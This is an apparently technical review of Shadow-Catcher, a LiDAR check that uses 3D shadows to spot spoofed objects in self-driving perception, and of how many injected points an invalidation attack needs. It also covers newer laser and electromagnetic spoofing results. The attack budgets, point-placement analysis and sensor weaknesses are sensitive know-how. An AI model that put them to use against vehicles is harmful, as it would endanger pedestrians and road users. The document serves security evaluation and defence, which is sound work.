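Hau's group wanted a check that would also work for pedestrians and cyclists, so they based it on the 3D shadow behind an object instead of its bounding box. Most of the ground behind a fake object made of few points is still visible to the LiDAR.

Shadow-Catcher first works out where the shadow should be. Looking down from above, it draws lines from the sensor to the four corners of the detected box, and the two outermost lines become the sides of the shadow. The length of the shadow is

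l = d·h / (H − h),

where H is the height of the sensor, h the height of the object and d the distance to the object's far side. This comes from similar triangles. A beam that just clears the top of the object has dropped by H − h over the distance d, and it must drop by another h to reach the ground. With a sensor 2 metres high and a child 1.2 metres tall whose far side is 8 metres away, the shadow is 8 × 1.2/0.8 = 12 metres long. For an adult of 1.7 metres in the same place it is about 45 metres. If the object is as tall as the sensor, the formula gives no finite length, and a maximum has to take over.

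Next, Shadow-Catcher collects the points in this region that lie no more than 0.2 metres above the ground. Hau and colleagues found that this slice worked better than the other heights they tested from 0.1 to 0.6 metres, a flat view from above, and a volume that followed the actual beams. It leaves out branches, signs and most of any taller object further back, but keeps the ground reflections that would show an object to be fake. False points that an attacker injects higher up in the shadow therefore do not count. A position error of 10 centimetres, about what Sun's group had, is half the height of the slice.

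A rule that rejected any object with a point in its shadow would reject too many real ones. Detection boxes are larger than the objects in them, so the calculated shadow tends to be too large as well, and stray points turn up near its edges. Shadow-Catcher therefore gives each point two weights. Let u be the point's position along the shadow, from 0 at the near edge to 1 at the far end, and let v be its position across the shadow, from 0 on the centre line to 1 at the side. Then

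w_start = exp[(ln 0.5 / α)·u] and w_mid = exp[(ln 0.5 / α)·v].

Both weights start at 1 and halve each time u or v grows by α, a constant that sets how fast they fall. The smallest possible weight is w_min = exp(ln 0.5 / α). For a shadow containing T points, the anomaly score is

score = [Σ (w_start × w_mid) − T·w_min²] / [T·(1 − w_min²)].

The subtraction and division rescale the score to run from 0 to 1. Shadow-Catcher treats the object as genuine if the score is below 0.2 and as anomalous otherwise.

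When a shadow contains a single point, T = 1. If the point lies on the centre line at the near edge, both weights are 1 and the score is (1 − w_min²)/(1 − w_min²) = 1, the maximum. If it lies in a far outer corner, both weights equal w_min and the score is 0. Both results hold for any α. The other rows below use α = 0.5, chosen only for illustration, which makes w_min 0.25.

| Position of the only point in the shadow | w_start | w_mid | Score |
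|---|---|---|---|
| Near edge, centre line | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Halfway along, centre line | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Halfway along, halfway to the side | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Far end, side boundary | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

One false point is therefore enough to make a real object anomalous, and with this α the point need not be especially well placed. Hau and colleagues point out that a single point can trigger the detector. The score is an average over the points in the shadow, so two hundred points at the near edge of the centre line score no higher than a single point there.

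Averaging gives some protection to shadows that already contain noise. If a shadow holds n₀ points that all score 0, and the attacker adds k points that score 1, the new score is k/(n₀ + k). This reaches 0.2 when k is n₀/4, so the attacker needs 2 false points for a shadow with 8 harmless points at its far corners and 10 for one with 40, both still small numbers compared with a budget of 200. Averaging also helps an attacker who wants to get a ghost past the check, since extra points near the far corners lower the ghost's score.

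### How well the first stage catches ghosts

The method requires real objects to have visible shadows, and nearly all of them did in the hand-labelled scans (597 of 607). Pedestrians had the lowest share, 41 of 45, compared with 439 of 444 cars. The ten objects without a shadow of their own were mostly in crowded scenes, such as when a person stands right in front of a car and the two cast a single shadow.

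To test detection, Hau and colleagues copied the points of real cars, pedestrians and cyclists, cut each copy down to 200 points within 10 degrees, and placed it 5 to 8 metres ahead of the car carrying the LiDAR. They added each type of fake object separately to 200 KITTI scenes, making 600 attack scenes, and deleted the genuine points that the fake ones would have replaced. With the 0.2-metre slice, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.94 for cars, 0.95 for pedestrians and 0.96 for cyclists. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake object scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

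The threshold of 0.2 gave a true positive rate of 0.94, a false positive rate of 0.069 and an accuracy of 0.94. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because the boxes came from KITTI's labels and the known positions of the ghosts rather than from a detector. The remaining 5.5 percent of ghosts got past CARLO because of misplaced boxes.

Most of the fake objects that Shadow-Catcher missed stood in front of areas where the scanner had recorded no ground, so their shadows looked empty, as real shadows would. The false positives occurred when a larger object stood behind a real one. Hau and colleagues call these very rare, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of nearly 7 percent. They also consider them less dangerous, because the system will still accept the larger object. That is reasonable when a cyclist is directly in front of a van, since the car has to stop for the van too,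 but the argument gets weaker as the gap between them grows.

The check also has a limited range because ground returns thin out with distance. A patch of 2 by 2 metres contains 859 ground points at 5 to 10 metres away, 288 at 10 to 15 metres and 196 at 15 to 20 metres. Far enough away, an attacker with 200 points can displace enough of them to give a ghost a convincing shadow. Hau and colleagues put the safe limit at 10 metres, which covers the sudden obstacles that worried them most.

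They also describe Shadow-Catcher as at least 2.17 times faster than earlier work, but that figure compares Shadow-Catcher's worst case of 46.6 milliseconds with 100 milliseconds for CARLO's free-space check alone. CARLO as a whole averaged 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle. Shadow-Catcher averaged 4.4 milliseconds for a genuine car and about 20 for a ghost car, so which system is faster depends on the number of ghost cars.

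### The second stage: clusters in the shadow

One injected point can make the first stage flag a real object's shadow as anomalous, so the second stage has to protect against invalidation. It runs only on anomalous shadows and labels each one a "ghost attack" or an "invalidation attack". The "invalidation attack" label means that the object is real and someone has tampered with its shadow, so a pedestrian who gets this label still counts as genuine.

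The sorting relies on how the points group together. The scanner still detects much of the road behind a ghost, and these road returns form many dense groups, while a few false points behind a real pedestrian do not. Shadow-Catcher finds the groups with DBSCAN, a standard clustering method. A point can start a cluster if at least 6 points, including itself, lie within 0.2 metres of it. The cluster takes in all of those points, then spreads in the same way from any of them that also have enough neighbours. DBSCAN treats the remaining points as noise.

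This produces two features, the number of clusters and the mean number of points per cluster. A lone false point forms no cluster, even at the most sensitive spot, so both features are zero, as they are for most undisturbed real objects. Hau and colleagues found no clusters in 86.2 percent of genuine shadows (1,899 of 2,202) and 4.4 percent of ghost shadows (24 of 543). To get a pedestrian rejected, an attacker has to build several clusters of at least six points each, close to the ground and in the right places. Hau's group went on to analyse this attack.

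They trained six classifiers on 80 percent of these shadows and tested them on the rest:

| Classifier | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.962 | 0.953 |
| Random forest | 0.969 | 0.938 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 0.960 | 0.978 |
| Support vector machine, polynomial of degree 2 | 0.965 | 0.981 |
| Support vector machine, polynomial of degree 3 | 0.967 | 0.971 |
| Support vector machine, radial basis function | 0.974 | 0.967 |

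Hau and colleagues chose the degree-2 polynomial for its AUC of 0.981. The accuracies are hard to tell apart because the test set held about 550 shadows, and the gap between 0.965 and 0.974 amounts to about five of them. Genuine shadows outnumbered ghost shadows four to one, so a program that always answered "genuine" would have an accuracy of 0.80.

The choice of method matters more for invalidation than these close results suggest. Each of the six methods can draw a differently shaped boundary between the two classes, and the shape determines how many false points it takes to get a real object classified as a ghost. The training data contained little information about this threshold. For the "invalidation attack" class, Hau and colleagues used ordinary genuine shadows, reasoning that an attacker starts from one. The classifier therefore learned to separate ghosts from unaltered real objects,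 and it had no examples of a real object whose shadow an attacker had filled with clusters.

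## The invalidation attack on Shadow-Catcher and its operating curve, 2020–2021

Hau and colleagues calculated how well Shadow-Catcher's second stage would withstand an invalidation attack. They looked for the smallest number of false points that would move a real object's shadow into the part of feature space where shadows are classified as ghosts, and compared that number with the 200 points their attacker could inject.

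### The optimisation problem

The classifier's two features are N_c, the number of clusters in the shadow, and ρ_c, the mean number of points per cluster. (Hau and colleagues call ρ_c a density, but it is a count per cluster and not per square metre.) If the shadow held n₀ points before the attack and the attacker adds n_p, then

n₀ + n_p = N_c × ρ_c, with n_p ≤ B.

The left side is the number of points now in the shadow, and the right side is the same number divided into clusters. Let F(ρ_c, N_c) be the classifier's output, equal to 1 for "ghost attack" and 0 for "invalidation attack". The attacker's problem is then to

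minimise n_p, subject to F((n₀ + n_p)/N_c, N_c) = 1 for some whole number N_c ≥ 1.

The attacker chooses how many points to add and how many clusters to make. With 60 points and an empty shadow, the options include 3 clusters of 20, 5 of 12 and 10 of 6. Each option gives a different position in feature space, and the attack works if any of these positions falls in the ghost region.

Hau and colleagues say that simple techniques such as bisection can solve this, because n_p is a single whole number and there are only two features. Bisection repeatedly halves a range that contains the answer. If 200 points are enough, the next test is 100. If 100 are too few, the next is 150. About eight tests narrow the range to one number.

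Bisection is reliable only if every number of points above the minimum also works. The formula does not guarantee this, because it fixes the total at exactly n₀ + n_p. Suppose a classifier reports a ghost only for shadows with 5 to 10 clusters that average 6 to 10 points each. Starting from an empty shadow, 30 points are enough, and so are 100. But exactly 200 points cannot work, because 10 clusters averaging 10 points hold only 100. With a budget of 200, a bisection that began by testing the full budget would find no attack and wrongly classify the object as safe.

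Such a region is possible here because the boundary of a degree-2 support vector machine with two features is a conic section, which may be an ellipse around the ghost region.

Real attackers can leave part of the budget unused, and allowing for this solves the problem. A budget of 200 points can then do whatever 30 points can, so the answer changes from "no" to "yes" only once as the budget grows. But each test must then cover all the smaller totals too, so it is easier to check every combination of total and cluster number. For an empty shadow, up to 200 points and clusters of at least six, there are only 3,267 combinations. This caution about bisection is an inference from the equations and does not undermine the published result, which comes from a plot.

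### The maximum operating curve

The plot has the two features as its axes. For each budget, Hau and colleagues drew the combinations an attacker can reach by spending all of it, and called the result the maximum operating curve (MOC). From an empty shadow, two of these curves run through the following positions:

| Clusters | Mean points per cluster, B = 200 | Mean points per cluster, B = 20 |
|---|---|---|
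| 1 | 200 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 40 | out of reach |
| 10 | 20 | out of reach |
| 20 | 10 | out of reach |
| 33 | 6.1 | out of reach |

Doubling the number of clusters halves their mean size, so each curve is a hyperbola. It runs from a single large cluster to as many small clusters as DBSCAN will recognise. DBSCAN needs six points to start a cluster, so 20, 40, 60, 100 and 200 points make at most 3, 6, 10, 16 and 33 clusters respectively. Clusters that touch can share edge points, which DBSCAN assigns to only one of them, so an unusual layout might slightly exceed these limits. The plot shows smooth lines, but only whole numbers of clusters are possible.

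Each curve is the outer edge of the combinations an attacker can reach with a given number of points. Combinations that need fewer points lie between the curve and the axes, on the curves for smaller budgets. If the whole area between the axes and the 200-point curve, including the curve itself, lies outside the ghost region, no attack on an empty shadow can succeed with 200 points or fewer.

Each point on a maximum operating curve is a pair of feature values for one object, which the attacker changes while the classifier stays the same. An ROC curve has a similar name, but its points are pairs of error rates, which change as the defender moves the threshold over a fixed set of objects. The chosen classifier's AUC of 0.981 therefore does not measure how close the operating curves come to the ghost region.

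### Two hundred points from an empty shadow

Hau and colleagues drew curves for 20, 40, 60, 100 and 200 points. They started each curve at (0,0), meaning zero clusters of zero points, because 86.2 percent of genuine shadows are there. All five curves stayed outside the ghost region, and the researchers concluded that an attacker needs "200 or more points" to succeed.

This is a lower bound on the minimum number of points the attacker needs. If no arrangement of 200 points works, the attacker needs at least 201, but the plotted curves do not show whether the minimum is closer to 210 or 800.

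The position (0,0) also holds 4.4 percent of the ghost shadows. A classifier that uses only these two features cannot separate those ghosts from the genuine objects there, and flagging everything at that position would reject most genuine objects. The ghost region therefore has to start some distance from the origin, and that gap protects real objects with empty shadows.

The width of the gap depends heavily on the classifier. In the early version, *GhostBuster*, the group compared a linear support vector machine with a degree-2 one. Their accuracies were 0.964 and 0.962, and both had an AUC of 0.972, so ordinary testing gave no reason to prefer either. Under attack, the linear classifier withstood 20 points but not 40, while the degree-2 classifier withstood 100 and, by the group's account, failed by 200. Hau and colleagues put the difference at roughly ten times as many points. Their curves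 are consistent with a ratio anywhere from 2.5 to 9.5, so this estimate is at about the upper limit.

They do not explain the difference, but the geometry suggests a reason. A linear classifier adds up the two features with fixed weights, and for a given number of points such a sum is largest at one end of the operating curve. Take an invented rule that reports a ghost when ρ_c + 2N_c is at least 42:

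| Arrangement that just reaches 42 | Points needed |
|---|---|
| 10 clusters of 22 | 220 |
| 18 clusters of 6 | 108 |
| 1 cluster of 40 | 40 |

The attack that needs the fewest points puts them in one dense clump, which looks very different from the road points behind a ghost. In an example from *GhostBuster*, the ghost's shadow had 16 clusters and the attacked genuine shadow had one. A degree-2 classifier can also use the product N_c × ρ_c, which is the total number of clustered points, the quantity the attacker's budget limits. A boundary where this product is constant has the same shape as the operating curves, so the attacker gains nothing by dividing the points differently.

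The two versions of the work also report different results for a budget of 200 points, which was enough to defeat the degree-2 classifier in the first version but not in the published one. Between the two versions, the group lowered the slice above the ground from 0.3 to 0.2 metres, raised DBSCAN's minimum from five points to six, and retrained the classifier on a different set of shadows. The DBSCAN change directly shrinks the reachable set, because 200 points can form 40 clusters of five but only 33 of six. The other two changes can move the boundary. The published figure of 200 therefore applies to one configuration, and the group chose at least the slice height for how well it detected ghosts, not for how well it resisted invalidation.

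### Assumptions that make the attacker stronger

Hau and colleagues call their adversary very strong because it can predict the best combination of cluster number and size, identify where the points have to go, and put them there. It also knows the features and the decision boundary. These assumptions don't weaken a lower bound on the number of points needed, because if an ideal attacker needs more than 200 points, a less capable one does too.

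Their problem also omits two restrictions that a real attacker would face. One is that Shadow-Catcher's second stage runs only if the first stage gives the shadow an anomaly score of at least 0.2. Clusters in the outer corners of the shadow might leave the score too low, but an attacker could probably avoid this by placing them along the centre line. With the illustrative decay constant of 0.5 from the previous section, even a point at the far end of that line scores 0.2.

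The other restriction is that false points in a pedestrian's shadow replace genuine points on her. After an attack with 200 points, the average KITTI pedestrian would keep 255 of her 455 points at 5 to 10 metres. At 10 to 15 metres she would keep about seven of 207, too few for most detectors to report her, so the attack would hide her instead of invalidating her. At 15 to 20 metres she has 99 points, so an attacker could get 200 into her shadow only by also using the lines that pass beside her body but within the slightly oversized box.

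The average KITTI car, by contrast, still has 405 points at 15 to 20 metres, according to Hau and colleagues. With this boundary and an empty shadow, an invalidation attack that needs more than 200 points is realistic against cars and nearby pedestrians, but hardly against pedestrians further away. This limit is an inference from the published point counts, and the robustness test did not include it.

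### Assumptions that make the defence look stronger

Assumptions that favour the defender are more serious, because they can make the lower bound wrong. The most important is the empty start. Suppose a genuine shadow already contains 10 clusters of 10 points, perhaps from a hedge behind the object, so that n₀ is 100. An attacker with 200 points can bring the total to 300:

| Use of the 200 added points | Clusters | Mean points per cluster |
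|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the existing clusters | 10 | 30 |
| Add 20 clusters of 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Add 33 clusters, as small as possible | 43 | 7.0 |

(The equation alone would also allow 50 clusters of six, but adding points cannot break up existing clusters.) All three positions lie on the operating curve for adding 300 points to an empty shadow, which is outside the range of the published plot. For this object, the published result rules out only attacks that add at most 100 points, bringing the total to no more than 200. In general, for a shadow that starts with n₀ points, it rules out attacks that add up to 200 − n₀ points, so it rules out none if the shadow starts with 200 or more.

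Shadows like this are uncommon but not extremely rare. The counts in the published paper imply that 303 of the 2,202 genuine shadows contain at least one cluster and that 101 contain ten or more. Hau and colleagues also write that 91.6 percent of the genuine shadows with clusters average fewer than 10 points per cluster, but the count they give, 2,019 of 2,202, evidently includes the 1,899 shadows with no clusters. Of the 303 shadows with clusters, only 120 average fewer than 10 points per cluster, and the other 60 percent average 10 or more.

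Hau and colleagues described genuine shadows with these features as opportunities for an adversary, and expected a "least effort adversary" to pick targets that the first stage was already likely to flag. They still drew every operating curve from (0,0).

A shadow at (0,0) may still contain stray points that are too far apart for DBSCAN to group, and an attacker can build clusters around them. Making 33 clusters of six takes 198 injected points in an empty shadow, but only 165 if each cluster can include a stray point that is already there. The full 200-point bound may therefore hold for fewer than the 86.2 percent of genuine shadows that have no clusters.

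The test also considers one scan at a time, so it could overstate or understate the difficulty of a real attack, depending on how the car responds to a flag. A scanner that turns ten times a second makes 50 scans during a five-second approach, and the contents of a shadow change as the car moves and other objects pass behind. If one false flag is enough to affect the car, the attacker can wait for a scan in which the shadow is already cluttered. If the car acts only on persistent flags, the attacker has to keep the object in the ghost region scan after scan, which is harder than the published problem.

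Another weakness is that the boundary comes from ghosts placed only 5 to 8 metres ahead. DBSCAN looks for neighbours within 0.2 metres, and Hau and colleagues' ground counts for KITTI suggest that a circle of that radius on open road would contain about 27 ground points at 5 to 10 metres, 9 at 10 to 15, 6 at 15 to 20 and 3 at 20 to 25. A more distant ghost would therefore have fewer and smaller clusters in its shadow. To catch it, a designer would have to extend the ghost region towards the origin, which would make real objects easier to invalidate.

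Hau and colleagues expect higher-resolution scanners to make Shadow-Catcher more robust, provided that attackers' capabilities do not improve to match. More ground points behind each ghost would move the ghosts' features further from the origin, so a retrained classifier could leave a wider gap between ghosts and real objects.

Finally, the training set used clean genuine shadows in place of attacked ones. Most of these lie at or near (0,0), and most ghosts lie far away, so the training data barely constrain where the boundary runs between them. Attacked shadows would lie in this area. Adding simulated attacked shadows to the training set, labelled as invalidation attacks, should push the boundary outwards and raise the number of points an attacker needs.

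Shadow-Catcher treats an object under an invalidation attack as real, so enlarging that region would also make it easier for ghosts to pass. An adversary could try to make a ghost's shadow resemble that of a real object under attack. Hau and colleagues did not train a classifier this way, so nobody knows how many ghosts it would let through.

Later work by the group did not settle these points. Hau, Demetriou and Lupu (2022) used shadows to find objects that an attacker had hidden from the detector, in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They assumed the attacker leaves the shadows alone, so their experiments do not test invalidation again. Hau's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Exploiting contextual anomalies to detect perception attacks on cyber-physical systems*, describes the 3D shadow as a robust verifier of genuine objects. The operating curves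 support that description for empty shadows and budgets up to 200 points, but only in part for the 303 genuine shadows that already contain clusters.

### From one object to a whole population

The same analysis works for any anomaly-based defence. Let R_B(x) be the reachable set of a genuine object x for a budget of B changes, and let S be the region where the defence rejects objects. An attack can succeed if R_B(x) and S overlap, so the object's minimum budget, b*(x), is the smallest B for which they do. An object that the defence rejects without any attack has a minimum budget of zero.

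Minimum budgets vary from object to object, so a fair description of a defence needs all of them. Define

V(B) = share of genuine objects with b*(x) ≤ B.

This is the security evaluation curve for an ideal invalidation attack, and as B grows it can only stay level or rise.

Consider an invented classifier that reports a ghost when a shadow has at least 15 clusters averaging at least 14 points. The smallest total that qualifies is 15 × 14 = 210 points, and an attacker has to supply whatever is missing:

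| Genuine shadow before the attack | Number of objects, of 100 | Minimum budget | V at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 clusters of 12 | 2 | 30 | 2% |
| 10 clusters of 10 | 5 | 110 | 7% |
| 3 clusters of 8 | 8 | 186 | 15% |
| Empty | 85 | 210 | 100% |

An attacker with 200 points can invalidate 15 of these 100 objects, and one with 210 can invalidate all of them. An evaluation that started only from empty shadows and tested up to 200 points would correctly find that 200 are too few. It would miss the 15 objects that can be invalidated with 200 points, and it would not show that 10 more points are enough for the rest.

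Shadow-Catcher very likely has a cliff of this kind, because 86.2 percent of its genuine shadows share one starting position. An attacker with enough points to defeat one empty shadow can defeat nearly all the others, at least where enough lines of sight are available. The operating curves show only that the cliff is somewhere above 200 points, so a difference of ten points could have a very large effect or none.

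Computing V(B) would not have been difficult. It requires repeating the search for each of the 2,202 genuine shadows, with at most a few thousand combinations for each budget of this size. Stray points and merging clusters would complicate the calculation, but even an approximate curve would be more informative than a single bound for the most common case.

### More features and unknown boundaries

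Shadow-Catcher is unusually easy to analyse because it has two features and one equation connects them to the budget. A plot shows whether the curves enter the ghost region. With five or ten features, a simple plot can't show this, and a tester has to search for attacks by computer. Gradient descent, which worked on the PDF classifiers, is poorly suited to cluster counts because five points close together change nothing, but a sixth creates a cluster. The tester would have to try different arrangements of points, and failing to find an attack would not prove that none exists.

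An extra feature does not necessarily make the attack harder. The total number of clustered points would add no constraint, because it is the product of the two existing features. The number of points on the object's body might help the attacker, because false points in the shadow also lower this number, making the object look more like a ghost made with a limited budget, which has few points on its body. The defender gains most from a feature that false points cannot change, or that they move away from the values typical of ghosts.

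If the system rejects any object that fails a single check, each added check makes a fake harder to pass off, because the fake must satisfy all of them. It also gives an attacker another way to invalidate a real object, since spoiling one check is enough. A single classifier that reports a ghost only when several features look suspicious together would not have this weakness.

For this reason, evidence about fakes does not automatically apply to invalidation attacks. *That Person Moves Like A Car* describes PercepGuard, a defence that checks whether an object's movement over time fits the category the perception system has given it. Adding context, such as the speed of the car carrying the sensors, made PercepGuard much harder to fool, even for attackers who knew how it worked. But those attackers wanted a wrong category to pass the check, and the extra context might help an attacker who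 wants a correct category to fail it.

An attacker who does not know the boundary cannot calculate the minimum budget and has to allow a margin, for example by aiming for the middle of the ghost region instead of its nearest edge. Keeping the trained classifier secret therefore helps, but it is not strong protection, because KITTI and DBSCAN are public and the published method is detailed enough to build an approximate copy. An attacker who relies on a copy might still misjudge the attack. Someone who planned a 200-point attack using the classifier in *GhostBuster* would have expected it to succeed, but it would have failed against the published version.

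## The 200-point limit after new measurements of LiDAR spoofing, 2023–2026

When Hau and colleagues tested Shadow-Catcher, 200 points was the most that anyone had injected into a LiDAR scan. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues altered thousands of points per scan in *You Can't See Me* (2022), and later groups altered even more. This increase does not necessarily make real objects proportionally easier to discredit, because an invalidation attack needs its points in particular places and each false point replaces a real measurement.

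### Thousands of false points

*PLA-LiDAR* (2023) describes a laser attack that injected up to 4,200 points in chosen shapes and worked against two commercial sensors. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, studied nine LiDAR models, whereas most earlier work had used only the Velodyne VLP-16. On the VLP-16, they injected 6,523 points from 2 metres away indoors and 6,514 from 10 metres away outdoors in daylight. Both sets of points spanned more than 80 degrees.

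Sato's group also measured chosen pattern injection, the ability to place injected points at positions selected in advance. Earlier papers had assumed this ability, including Hau and colleagues' paper in its robustness test. Sato's group achieved it on the VLP-16 with patterns shaped like a car, a person and a line of text. Injected points can move only along the sensor's beams, and their apparent distance is subject to two errors. Within one scan, each point misses its target by about 10 centimetres. From one scan to the next, the whole pattern also shifts by about 35 centimetres.

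CARLO and Shadow-Catcher both assume that an attacker cannot inject enough points, accurately enough, to imitate a real object. Sato and colleagues conclude from their attack's capabilities that this assumption no longer holds, but they did not test either defence against the attack. Their conclusion is about ghost objects that look real. For invalidation, Shadow-Catcher's published operating curves stop at 200 points, so they don't show how it performs against an attacker who can inject 6,000.

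Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report the largest count in *PhantomLiDAR*, where they injected more than 16,000 points into a VLP-16 using electromagnetic interference instead of laser light. Those points formed a wall almost all the way around the sensor, so the count does not show how precisely they could place points. They injected a pedestrian-shaped pattern in a separate test. They give the range of their attacks as 4 metres, against more than 30 for lasers. They note that counts are comparable only at the same rotation speed, and they put the best earlier attacks at about 3,000 points at the speed they used.

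Benchmarks have changed more slowly. The *ATLAS* benchmark of Zhang and colleagues has three injection budgets, of 100–200, 300–500 and 500–1,000 points. The highest reaches five times the limit in the Shadow-Catcher test but is still well below the 4,200 points that they cite as demonstrated.

### Why control fails on most sensors

Sato and colleagues counted injected points on seven of their nine sensors, and only the VLP-16 allowed chosen pattern injection.

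| Sensor | Points injected | Share of the points in the attacked sector | Obstacle to accurate placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | 6,523 | 98.5% | none |
| VLP-32c | 9,711 | 82.9% | beams fire in pairs |
| Horizon | 19,182 | 79.9% | random timing |
| Helios | 3,203 | 19.4% | random timing |
| L515 | 321 | 0.1% | random timing |
| XT32 | 113 | 2.1% | pulse fingerprint |
| OS1-32 | 28 | 43.8% | random timing; 32 beams fire at once |

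In simultaneous firing, the sensor sends out several beams at once. A false pulse is wide enough to reach all the matching receivers, so they all record the same distance. On the VLP-32c, false points therefore come in pairs. The OS1-32 fires a vertical column of 32 beams, so a false pulse creates 32 false points at the same distance but different heights. Its beams are about 25 centimetres apart at 10 metres, so only one point of the column could fall in the 20-centimetre slice above the ground that Shadow-Catcher examines. The others would remove points from the object without helping the attacker.

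Timing randomisation varies the interval between pulses. An attacker who cannot predict when a pulse will leave the sensor cannot choose the delay that produces a particular distance. Every nanosecond of error moves the false point by 15 centimetres. On the Helios, the intervals have a standard deviation of about 5 nanoseconds, which makes 0.75 metres. On the Horizon they vary evenly over 0.3 microseconds, so a point may land up to 22.5 metres on either side of its target. (The paper lists twice these distances, apparently because the conversion omitted the division by two that its own formula includes.)

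With pulse fingerprinting, the sensor marks its pulses and accepts only returns that carry the mark. The XT32 seems to send two pulses in quick succession for each measurement and check the gap between them. A few false pulses still had the right gap by coincidence, which accounts for the 113 points. A more complex mark would be harder to match, but eye-safety rules limit the total light the sensor can emit. Dividing that light among N pulses reduces the sensor's range to roughly 1/√N of its single-pulse value, so four pulses would halve it.

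The attack injected only 28 points into the OS1-32's output, mainly because the attacking laser did not match the sensor's unusual wavelength, so the low count is weak evidence that the sensor's timing randomisation works. The attack could not cover the Helios's unusually tall field of view, but in the middle of that view the Helios was about as vulnerable as the others.

Researchers have also controlled a sensor other than the VLP-16. Jin and colleagues injected their pedestrian pattern into an RS-16, another rotating model, which Sato's group did not test. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) designs the shape and timing of false points to mislead a vehicle about its own position. The safer reading of Sato's result is that accurate placement depends on a predictable firing pattern, which newer sensors often lack.

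### What badly placed points would do to Shadow-Catcher

An attacker with poor control over the injected points might trigger Shadow-Catcher's first stage, for which one point can be enough, without forming the dense clusters that the second stage requires.

With a sensor 2 metres above the road, a beam is within 20 centimetres of the ground only for the last tenth of its path. A beam that crosses a pedestrian's thighs at 8 metres would reach the road at about 12 metres, so a false point on it counts only if it appears between 10.8 and 12 metres. Suppose an attacker aims 200 points at the middle of such stretches and the sensor accepts them all:

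| Sensor | Placement error | Points expected in the slice, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | 10 cm for each point, 35 cm for the whole pattern | 180 |
| Helios | 75 cm for each point | 115 |
| Horizon | up to 22.5 m either way | 5 |

On the VLP-16, clusters would stay mostly intact. The 35-centimetre shift moves all the points together, so the gaps between them stay nearly the same. The 10-centimetre error is independent for each point, but two points aimed at the same distance would still be within 20 centimetres of each other along the beam, which is Shadow-Catcher's clustering radius, about 84 percent of the time.

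On the Horizon, five scattered points could easily trigger the first stage, but they are too few to form even one cluster, so the second stage would still treat the object as real.

The XT32 gives a similar result for a different reason. If it accepts 2.1 percent of false points, about ten would appear in the shadow of a pedestrian with 455 points. Ten points form at most one cluster, and even the published curve for 20 points stays outside the ghost region when the shadow starts empty.

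The Helios is the worrying case because its randomisation may be adequate against phantom cars but too weak against invalidation. In Sato and colleagues' simulations, randomisation like the Helios's cut the share of phantom cars that one detector reported from 100 percent to 2 percent. But a phantom car needs roughly the right shape, whereas clutter in a shadow only has to be in the right area and dense enough. More than half of the points would still land in the slice, and some would probably form clusters by chance.

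Nobody seems to have tested invalidation attacks with the measured spoofing errors. Hau and colleagues considered only ideally placed points, while Sato's group checked whether detectors reported phantom cars or missed real ones. The attacks could be tested without a laser by applying the measured errors to false points in KITTI scans and running both stages on the results.

Preprocessing could weaken a random attack further. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) observe in *SLAMSpoof* that ordinary preprocessing easily removes scattered noise, so a system that cleans its scans first might not raise even a first-stage alarm. Damage to the target could also weaken the attack. An attack that overwrites 80 percent of the points in a sector, as on the Horizon, would leave about 90 of a pedestrian's 455 points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform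 Representation* (2026) describes the output of such attacks as almost random noise. The detector would then be likely to miss the pedestrian altogether, so the defence would have no box to reject.

### Can a point appear behind a solid body?

All of this assumes that a false point can appear behind a pedestrian, where no laser beam can reach. This is possible because a false pulse that arrives later than the pedestrian's reflection registers as a point further away, even though the pulse does not come from there.

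Physical experiments support this. In 2015, Petit's group produced false walls that appeared far behind a real one. Sato and colleagues moved a whole row of real measurements much further from a Leddar Pixell, a sensor that lights up a wide area at once instead of scanning it.

In the *ATLAS* simulation, Zhang and colleagues discard false points that fall behind real returns, in effect treating the false points as parts of a solid phantom that real objects can hide. This simplification is reasonable for a phantom car on an open road, but it does not show that an attacker cannot put points in a shadow.

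The sensor's return mode determines which points survive. A single pulse can produce several reflections, for instance from a window and from the wall behind it, and the sensor keeps only some of them. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that all the popular rotating sensors they compared keep only the strongest return by default. Most can be set to keep the last return instead, or to keep two returns.

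In strongest-return mode, the false pulse has to be brighter than the pedestrian's reflection to replace it. In last-return mode, a false point behind her should replace her reflection because it arrives later. Two-return mode could be worse for the defence, because the sensor might record both the pedestrian and the false point behind her. The attacker could then fill her shadow without removing any points from her body. In the same study, bright false pulses suppressed genuine returns in all three modes, but those pulses imitated objects right next to the sensor, so the result does not show what would happen with points in a shadow.

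### Points taken from the object

In the default mode, the loss of object points to the shadow matters far more for some objects than for others. The table uses the average KITTI counts from Hau and colleagues and the upper ends of two *ATLAS* budgets:

| Object and distance | Points on the object | Share lost to 200 false points | To 500 | To 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 5–10 m | 2,040 | 10% | 25% | 49% |
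| Car, 10–15 m | 865 | 23% | 58% | not enough points |
| Car, 15–20 m | 405 | 49% | not enough points | not enough points |
| Cyclist, 5–10 m | 651 | 31% | 77% | not enough points |
| Pedestrian, 5–10 m | 455 | 44% | not enough points | not enough points |

Most of the increase in point budgets since 2020 is therefore useless against a pedestrian. An attacker who can inject 6,000 points can still use only the 455 or so beams that hit her, plus a few that pass close beside her. Against a car at the same distance, the larger budgets can help substantially.

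In *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, Hau, Co and colleagues (2021) measured how well detectors work when objects lose points. They moved points from real objects in 3,769 KITTI scenes to random distances behind the objects. Their aim was to make the detector miss the object, but an invalidation attack manipulates the points in nearly the same way. For the detector Point-GNN, average precision for pedestrians of moderate difficulty fell from 70 to 64 percent with 20 displaced points, 39 percent with 100 and 27 percent with 200. (Average precision summarises how many objects a detector finds and how many of its reports are correct.) With 200 displaced points, both detectors they tested found fewer than a quarter of pedestrians and cyclists.

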